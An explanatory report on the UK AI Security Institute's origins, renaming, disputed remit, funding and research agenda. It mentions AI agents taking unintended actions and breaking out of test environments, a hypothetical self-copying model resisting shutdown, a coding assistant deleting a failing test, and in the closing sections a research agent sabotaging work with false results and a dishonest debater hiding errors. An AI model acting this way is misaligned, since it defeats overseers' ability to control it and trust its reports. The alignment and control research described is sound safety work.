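# How the UK AI Security Institute sets a government-directed AI safety research agenda

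## From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most advanced AI systems, often before their public release. They also look for ways to make such systems safer and report their findings to ministers. AISI publishes a list of the research it wants others to do and pays academics to do some of it. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and took its present name in February 2025.

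AISI was originally a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 when he was prime minister. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and split its work between other departments, according to the Institute for Government. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet of 22 July. Computer Weekly quoted a Labour peer giving the government's reason, that AI now required a "strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". In October, AISI's home page still described it as a DSIT directorate.

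AISI's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to add binding regulatory functions to its advisory role. Baroness Lloyd (2025) replied for the government on 28 October, in *AI Security Institute*, but did not say whether they did. She wrote that AISI was committed to "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious emerging risks, and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, under laws such as those on data protection and equality. Six months later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, again described AISI's role as building an evidence base for government decisions.

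Some parliamentarians think this is not enough. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* transcripts, an MP told a minister that relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. The minister cited the rules that apply at the point of use and new powers over chatbots.

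The prime minister listens to AISI. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham read to a committee of MPs from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). In the passage he read, the directors warn that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham named the institute as one source of the four principles for controlling AI that he announced at the same session.

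### Five terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses.

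Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. For example, a criminal with little training might use a model to search a company's software for weak points. In *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that this work no longer takes rare expertise, as it did until recently. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts on its own and that people cannot correct or stop, such as a program that copies itself to other computers when its operators try to shut it down.

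Alignment is research on making AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend. For example, researchers might study how to train a coding assistant to fix a faulty program instead of deleting the test that exposes the fault. AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

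### The Taskforce

AISI began as a taskforce with a different purpose. Sunak's government announced it in March 2023, and on 24 April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave it an initial £100 million. They called it the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are large models that are trained on huge amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about the economy. The taskforce was to build "sovereign" British capability in these models and spread their use across public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The money was for infrastructure and public procurement. The plan included safety largely because ministers thought businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

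Safety became a priority over the following months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI progress since 2018 and had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to build the most powerful systems. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus of his first months, ahead of an international summit that autumn.

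Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and promised him the same delegated authority so that he could make decisions quickly. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

In September the government changed the name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. The first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), described a new advisory board of experts from AI research and national security, and the start of AI research inside government. In a second report, Hogarth (2023) said that by 30 October the research team had tripled and its members had a combined 150 years of frontier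 AI research experience. The Taskforce had also signed up 11 partner organisations with expertise in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. Ministers had set up the Taskforce less than seven months earlier, largely to promote AI, but the institute took over only its safety research and evaluations. DSIT's policy staff kept the work of finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability.

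### The case for a government institute

DSIT had to explain why the state should do this work when companies already had safety teams and universities had researchers. Part of its answer, in the founding paper, was that developers researched the safety of their own systems but followed no common standard. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. A public institute could test systems free of commercial pressure.

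DSIT also argued that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, because these require secret knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, testers need to know which pieces of help would matter, and governments guard that knowledge closely. Finally, DSIT argued that ministers could not write effective rules for a technology they did not understand, and that international agreements needed a technical basis too.

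Of these arguments, only secrecy supports having a government tester in particular. It applies far better to weapons and cyber-attacks than to biased or misleading output, which outside researchers can study without a security clearance. A university laboratory or a charity could address the complaint about standards if companies gave it access. The need for evidence shows that ministers require expert advice, but they could in principle commission it from outside government.

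DSIT gave a more modest justification for research beyond testing, which was that the institute would take up work that academia and industry could not do or were not doing. The institute expected to consult a broad range of partners on its first research agenda. It might also pass information between companies, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rivals can tell one another.

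Ministers still make much the same case. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament of 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote, "We cannot rely solely on the companies". In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's experts to the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody was able to enforce them. The comparison fits AISI's expertise but not its authority, because the inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none.

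### Functions and risks

The founding paper gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions. The first was to evaluate advanced AI systems. The second was to carry out and encourage basic research on AI safety, which from 2024 included the Systemic Safety Grants to outside researchers. The third was to share information voluntarily with policymakers, companies, academics, other governments and the public.

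DSIT listed four areas for the early evaluations, and the range is wide:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both good and bad ends. Testers would ask how far a system could help with cyber-crime, biological or chemical weapons, or large disinformation campaigns.
- Societal impacts, among them biased output, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy, psychological effects, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
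- System safety and security. DSIT conceded that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined person from misusing a model, and it wanted to know exactly where they failed.
- Loss of control. Here the institute would look for the abilities that could make it possible, such as deceiving human operators, self-copying, adapting to attempts to intervene, and helping to build more powerful AI.

The examples of possible research were just as mixed, including methods for finding bias in models' training data, ways to weaken the "filter bubbles" that personalised assistants may create, and work on the problem that evaluators often underestimate what a system can do.

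DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Both were within the institute's scope in 2023, but almost everything in the list above counted as safety under these definitions.

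DSIT was careful not to overstate what an evaluation could prove. The tests would have no pass mark, and the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. DSIT hoped the tests would give early warning of the worst risks, but acknowledged that they might never reveal the limits of what a system can do.

### Recruiting researchers and gaining access to models

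The Taskforce had to compete for researchers with the companies that build frontier AI. Hogarth began with a public appeal, which the forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* reproduced in June 2023. He wrote, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", and asked specialists from anywhere in the world to get in touch. The founding paper also proposed staff secondments from companies and charities, and priority use of the government's new research supercomputers.

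The AI Security Institute describes itself as a "startup in the government", with the authority of a state body and the speed of a private firm. Many of its senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. In mid-2026 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and she became the institute's vice-chair that autumn (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). These hires bring in knowledge that the civil service could hardly have developed by itself. They also mean that the people who test the models and the people who build them often come from the same small professional community. Hogarth's sale of his shares shows that ministers saw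 the potential for conflicts of interest from the start.

The institute also attracts researchers with the chance to study unreleased models. This access depends on promises from the companies that build them. In June 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the Taskforce early or priority access for research and safety purposes, but the institute's founding paper said only that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. The arrangement has often worked. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

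AISI's access to new models faltered three months later. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to retain access before release, and that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. AISI needed ministers to negotiate because, unlike a regulator, it could not demand the models.

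### Money and staff

Accounts of AISI's budget usually start with the Taskforce's £100 million, which in April 2023 the government intended for infrastructure and procurement as well as safety. By November, however, DSIT was citing the whole sum as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. The founding paper promised to continue the Taskforce's funding for 2024 to 2025 as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

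By mid-2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million per financial year. It also had priority access to computing facilities in which the government was investing more than £1.5 billion. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards. The staff has grown from the small research team Hogarth assembled in 2023 to more than 100 technical specialists in October 2026, by Narayan's count.

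## The change of name in February 2025 and the dispute over narrowed priorities

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's the previous July, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he argued that the new name was closer to what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists studying the most serious emerging risks, and that they were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

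The institute also gained new work. Kyle launched a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study AI-assisted crime. Its subjects included AI-made images of child sexual abuse, reports of which had quadrupled in a year. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, would help AISI judge whether models could assist with dangerous science. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models that anybody can download. Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public.

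The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile, and much of the criticism began with that apparent conflict.

The timing also made people suspicious. Donald Trump had returned to the White House less than four weeks earlier. In the week of the announcement, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. *The AI Security era has begun*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the new name should be seen primarily as an attempt to please Trump.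 Kyle gave no such reason, and the evidence for it is mostly the timing.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement for DSIT's Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from AISI, to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how its Claude assistant could help government agencies, and that the company would keep working with AISI on evaluations. DSIT was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with economic growth while AISI, which is part of DSIT, tested the company's models.

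### The critics

The most widely reported objection came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on the social effects of data and AI. Mark Say quoted his statement at length in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security, and he praised the plan for fast action on criminal misuse. But he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He argued that ministers had promised to tackle a range of social harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would now do so. He also wanted someone to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment.

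Sunak had made such a promise. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he wanted the institute in 2023 to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Birtwistle told the newspaper that scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain showed how neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. Kyle had also linked the use of AI to trust, saying in Munich that businesses would use it only if they could trust it.

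Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, warned in The Independent that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those choices to the most powerful internet platforms.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was less concerned about bias, whose place in the remit it thought debatable. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguished safety, which concerns things that might fail by themselves, from security, which concerns attackers. A security institute might therefore study only harms that someone causes deliberately, such as fraud or cyber-attacks, and neglect models that malfunction while running a power grid or a water system. The group compared this to ignoring the condition of an aeroplane and worrying only about who is flying it.

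The group's list of risks matches the one in the press release, where every example has a human culprit, but it does not match Kyle's speech in Munich. Kyle said that AISI's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and he called the loss of control over advanced systems catastrophic. The criticism is stronger for ordinary malfunctions, such as a model misjudging demand for electricity, which involve neither an attacker nor a loss of control and which Kyle did not discuss.

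Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was concerned about the new ties with defence. Several large AI companies had recently announced that they would bring their models into national security work. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, warned that such models have security weaknesses and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate these dangers, but she feared that superficial testing, done "under the banner of security", would clear the models for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

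AISI has a partial answer to this, because it has refused since 2023 to declare any system safe. But a defence ministry could still treat a mild report as approval. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the testing had been thorough if the results went only to allies, as Kyle said they would under his new programme.

### The case for a narrower remit

Transformer's writer argued that calling measures against catastrophic risks "security" might protect them, and disagreed with critics who saw a retreat from those risks. In the newsletter's account, governments came under heavy pressure in 2023 to treat bias and ethics as part of "AI safety". Opponents of the work on bias then attacked everything under that label, and measures against catastrophic risks suffered too. Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, said the institute continued to take seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and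 control of AGI-like systems", meaning systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

The argument rests mainly on American politics, where Republicans had objected to parts of the safety agenda. It is a reasonable case for separating two kinds of work, but it does not answer Birtwistle's question of who would then do the work on bias. Transformer's writer called that work very important but expected it to make little political progress.

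Some security specialists expected less to change. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises searches for software flaws, pointed out that Britain appeared to be continuing some work usually classed as safety, such as preventing child sexual abuse material.

### Kyle's reply

Kyle answered on 24 February in a written statement to Parliament, saying that the new name better reflected the institute's remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on". His department addressed bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helped develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that AI systems are fit to use. Kyle (2025) gave the same answer that day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

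The claim about "always" does not fit the institute's founding paper, in which DSIT listed biased output and discrimination among the subjects for early evaluations. It also fits poorly with changes to AISI's website. Politico, quoted by Transformer, found that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models, and had deleted references to "unequal outcomes", AI "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability". The new text referred to keeping the public "safe and secure".

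Kyle may have been right that the staff's day-to-day work would not change. Hogarth said in the press release that the focus had been on security "from the start", and AISI may have assigned few researchers to some of the other subjects in its founding paper. If so, the government was withdrawing a promise more than ending existing work, and AISI had never done much of what Sunak promised.

Kyle's point about other parts of the department is weaker. A fund for new tools can help an employer whose recruitment software treats applicants unfairly, and assurance can help a company decide what to buy. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models before release, which is AISI's speciality. A bias in a frontier model can spread to thousands of products other companies build on that model.

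Kyle and Birtwistle both cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Birtwistle pointed to its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination. Kyle pointed to its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The report supports both points, so the disagreement was about which of these harms a small institute of specialists should study.

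### The priorities of 2023 and 2025 compared

AISI published its research agenda in May 2025, three months after the change of name. The agenda divides risks into six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The table compares these with the risks in the founding paper. The match is approximate because the two documents group risks differently.

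| Risk | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Included | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Dual-use science |
| Loss of control | Included | Autonomous systems |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Included | Human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Included, as "societal impacts" | Societal resilience |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No area of their own | Criminal misuse |
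| Bias and discrimination | Included | No domain |
| Loss of privacy | Included | No domain |

AISI thus kept most of its original subjects, and the clearest addition is criminal misuse. Birtwistle had feared an exclusive focus on national security, but two of the six domains are about society more broadly. The autonomous systems domain also covers harms without a human culprit, which the Center for AI Policy had feared would be excluded.

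Societal resilience was a new heading in 2025, but Politico's comparison suggests that AISI partly renamed an older strand. The new name does shift the emphasis from who gains and who loses from AI's impact on society to whether society can withstand a shock, such as the failure of an AI system on which many hospitals depend. Discrimination is less central to research on resilience because unequal treatment can go on for years without causing such a shock.

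The social strands have produced substantial research. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of political persuasion by AISI staff and university colleagues, who tested 19 language models on more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. They found that extra training for persuasion, and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, made models more persuasive but also tended to make them less accurate. Manipulation and damage to democracy had both been on the 2023 list, and AISI was studying them under its new name. But the study measured how far models can change people's opinions, not whether they treat some groups of people worse than others, which was the subject Birtwistle feared the government had abandoned.

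### Loss of control becomes the main concern

By late 2026, few people could argue that the change of name had pushed loss of control off AISI's agenda. In a parliamentary answer in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd had already listed autonomous systems among AISI's main subjects, along with cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, and crime. The danger became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had taken serious actions that their operators never intended. In each case, the agent had decided on its own how to do a task that people had set. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported such incidents.

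These incidents also show why misuse and loss of control are hard to study separately. A model that can hack into a computer for a criminal has much of the skill it would need to escape a test environment. Narayan also cited AISI's measurements of how long a cyber task the best models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024, that length had doubled every five months.

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, sent a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 saying that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They also raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop stronger successors without human involvement. That prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", they wrote, according to The Straits Times. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain"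 about their conclusion that capabilities could outpace human oversight, so the letter is more an informed warning than a forecast.

Burnham responded the next day with four principles, which he hopes to turn into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

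- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Loss of control comes first and misuse last. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also called the planned compact an agreement on "AI safety", the term Kyle removed from the institute's name 21 months earlier.

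### From the name to the powers

The debate about AISI has since shifted from what it studies to what authority it has. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October feature for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but thought it was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

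The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave a detailed answer on 18 November in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote that the report had set out many of the principles Burnham announced twelve days later. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and identified ten gaps in the country's defences, including no legal right to examine models, no duty on companies to report incidents, and no power to stop a release. They noted that agents had already broken out of test environments and entered government systems. They also wrote that, under the present voluntary arrangements, nobody can guarantee that a company will act when its own assessment of a model differs from the public one.

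Kyle had expected to close one of these gaps. Around the time of his Munich speech, he told The Times that Labour would pass laws requiring companies to submit their most powerful models for testing before release, Transformer reported. In November 2026 the committee was still asking for that power. Changing the institute's name was easier for the government than passing such laws, but it gave AISI no new authority over the companies.

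The MPs had also found it hard to question the institute. In a letter of 7 September to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested. The episode was minor, but AISI tests in confidence and reports to ministers, so Parliament has few ways other than such meetings to find out how AISI chooses its priorities.

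### Bias without a clear home

None of Burnham's four principles mentions bias. The hope that AI will be a force for good could cover bias on a generous reading, but its examples are science and medicine. Byrne's committee went further, proposing a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies for people whom AI harms.

The government still maintains that existing regulators can enforce equality law wherever an organisation uses AI. Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, disputed this in September 2026. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) puts equality and non-discrimination first among the key risks. It also explains that present protections often fail because people cannot see how a system works and struggle to identify what caused the harm. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know that software sorted the applications,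 let alone whether the fault lay with the employer, the software company or the frontier model underneath.

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), committee chair Alex Sobel called for a law covering the whole supply chain and a single AI regulator able to enforce it. Such a regulator could require tests for discrimination before a model reached employers or banks. AISI already has staff who can test frontier models, and it usually has early access to them, but ministers have told it to concentrate on other risks.

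## The research agenda of May 2025 and the case for steering research

AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025. The agenda describes what each team was doing and planned to do next, and is also an invitation to outsiders. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer, said AISI wanted to "galvanise other research bodies", according to *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a briefing from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

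### How AISI chooses its subjects

*Our Research Agenda* lists several factors that guide AISI's choices. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced systems make particularly bad. It also favours solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

These factors are broad, and AISI did not say how much weight each carries. The emphasis on the most advanced systems gives lower priority to harms that simpler software already causes, such as unfair sorting of job applications, which may be one reason bias has no domain of its own. The preference for work suited to government is the hardest to apply. It clearly fits research on weapons, which needs secret knowledge, but a university could do much of the mathematical work in the agenda. Irving (2026) wrote in *Reflections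 on AISI*, an essay on leaving his post as the institute's chief scientist, that AISI's work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes because AISI is an independent organisation full of talented people.

Most of the partners AISI named are parts of the state. It draws on the National Cyber Security Centre for its research on cyber-attacks, and on the Home Office and law enforcement for its research on crime. It also talks regularly with AI companies and other researchers about ways to keep AI systems under human control. Under every team's plans, AISI said that, after consulting experts, it might add topics "informed by government priorities". That phrase leaves ministers room to redirect the research, and AISI did not explain what would happen if they and the experts disagreed.

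Part of the agenda is secret. AISI gave no details of its work on dual-use science, the domain that covers chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. An academic therefore cannot tell whether AISI left out a question because it seemed unimportant or because staff were already working on it in private. AISI has published some work in this domain, including a study on 26 October 2026 of whether developers can make downloadable protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method worked, but further training might undo it.

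### Three routes to impact

AISI expects its research to have an effect in three ways. The first, which it calls "state awareness", is by keeping policymakers informed, above all those in the rest of the British government, the US government and national security bodies.

The second is to turn findings into best practices, standards and protocols that companies and other countries can adopt. Irving spent some of his first days at AISI helping to word the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI described the practices it thought developers most urgently needed, but added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

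The third is to act as an independent technical partner to AI companies. AISI tests their models, tells them about weaknesses and suggests fixes. For instance, it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous requests. This route depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

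All three routes depend on persuading governments or companies. Academics have an earlier role, as people who might do some of the research. AISI wrote that it would identify concrete problems and encourage outsiders to work on them through "problem books and grants".

### One entry in detail

The entry on societal resilience illustrates how much AISI promised. AISI argued that advanced AI is likely to disrupt institutions as it spreads, and that nobody has a clear picture of how critical sectors use it, how fast it will be adopted or how well Britain would cope. The institute would focus on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where they cannot control or consent to the use of AI. One example would be a hospital using AI to sort patient referrals.

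AISI planned to start by studying how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, combining large datasets with interviews, case studies and field observation. It would then model how large-scale risks develop, such as people relying too heavily on AI, interactions among many AI agents destabilising markets, unreliable answers endangering health, and labour market changes threatening the economy. Finally, it would report to policymakers and work with experts on practical remedies.

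This commits AISI to a subject and a kind of evidence, but not to dates, sample sizes or particular studies. AISI described the topics as a sample that it might expand. This flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but makes it hard to judge whether AISI has met its commitments.

Some later work fits the plan. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. That spring it studied what people use AI agents for by analysing 177,000 tools built for agents. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted someone to study the effects of AI on jobs. The pilot is a start, although a rise in productivity does not show whether anyone will lose work.

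### The argument for steering

Other teams study control, meaning safeguards such as monitoring and restricted permissions that should hold even if an AI system tries to get round them. AISI doubts these will be enough for much more capable systems, so it also has an alignment team. That team made the institute's fullest case for directing other people's research.

AISI had already outlined the plan in March 2025, in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It wanted to break alignment into a mapped set of problems and "funnel resources and energy" into them. The team gave its reasons in AISI's 7 May post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work.

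The team argues that different kinds of alignment research depend on one another. A method needs a theory of why it should work, experiments that test the theory, and engineering that makes the method affordable. A theorist might prove that some way of training AI produces honest systems, but the proof is of little use if training a system that way is too expensive. The most useful work for one researcher therefore depends on what others are doing, which is often hard to see. According to the team, researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others even when the whole effort depends on them.

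The team proposed that AISI map these dependencies, find specialists who had never worked on alignment, and fund them to fill the gaps. Researchers can work on many of the problems in parallel, and a mathematician can work on one without understanding the whole plan. The team thought the existing problems alone could provide enough work for ten times as many alignment theorists.

The team asserted that researchers neglect important problems but did not measure how often this happens. The claim is plausible, since academics need results they can publish. But it does not show that a government should set the research agenda, because a charity with enough money could do the same. Irving gave part of the missing argument in his essay, where he wrote that safety researchers inside AI companies pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink". If so, that is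 a good reason for someone outside the companies to fund the alternatives, but a weaker reason to have a single agenda.

### How a sketch exposes the gaps

The team uses safety case sketches to draw the map. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A sketch outlines such an argument for a future AI system and marks where evidence is missing, and each gap can become a research question.

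The team began with sketches of how to show that an AI system is honest. It reasoned that a deceptive system could hide other dangers, and that people could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than most other aspects of alignment.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked through in detail the hypothetical case of an AI agent that does research for an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research by reporting false results.

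The company would have trouble noticing, because its staff could not check everything the agent did. This is the problem of scalable oversight, or how to give an AI system accurate feedback during training when the human judges have limited skill and time. Debate is one proposed solution. One AI system gives an answer, a second looks for mistakes in it, and a judge decides which system is right. The winner receives a reward, which makes its winning behaviour more likely in future.

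*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave an example from programming. One system proposes a large change to a program, and a second system objects that one function will return the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses code from a shared library. The first cites the library's instructions, and the second replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge then only has to check the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

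Researchers hope that honesty will be the best way to win. If it is, they may be able to prove that training will produce a system with some desired property, given enough time, data and other resources. Such a proof is called an asymptotic guarantee. It would usually allow a small error rate, written ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, about one answer in a hundred could be wrong.

For the whole safety case to work, a developer would have to defend four claims:

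1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low once the agent is at work, because training continues.
4. The errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

The last claim is hard to establish, because a capable and hostile system might choose which ten answers to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assumed that every error would do as much damage as possible. They confined the agent to an offline data centre, which the company would regularly reset, so that a few errors could do only limited harm.

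### From a gap to a mathematical question

The second claim had a known weakness, the "obfuscated arguments" problem. A dishonest system can defend a false answer by splitting it into many difficult smaller claims. Both systems may detect that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can locate it in a reasonable time. Under the older rules, the honest system had to identify the mistake, so it could not win.

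The dishonest side can write such an argument in polynomial time, while the honest side may need exponential time to refute it. For illustration, suppose that writing an argument with 50 parts takes 50² steps, or 2,500, and that refuting it takes 2⁵⁰ steps, or more than a million billion.

This turns a worry about AI into a question for complexity theorists, the mathematicians and computer scientists who study how much computation a problem requires. The question is whether any rules for debate let the honest side win without using vastly more computation than the dishonest side. Theorists can work on it without knowing much about AI companies or chatbots.

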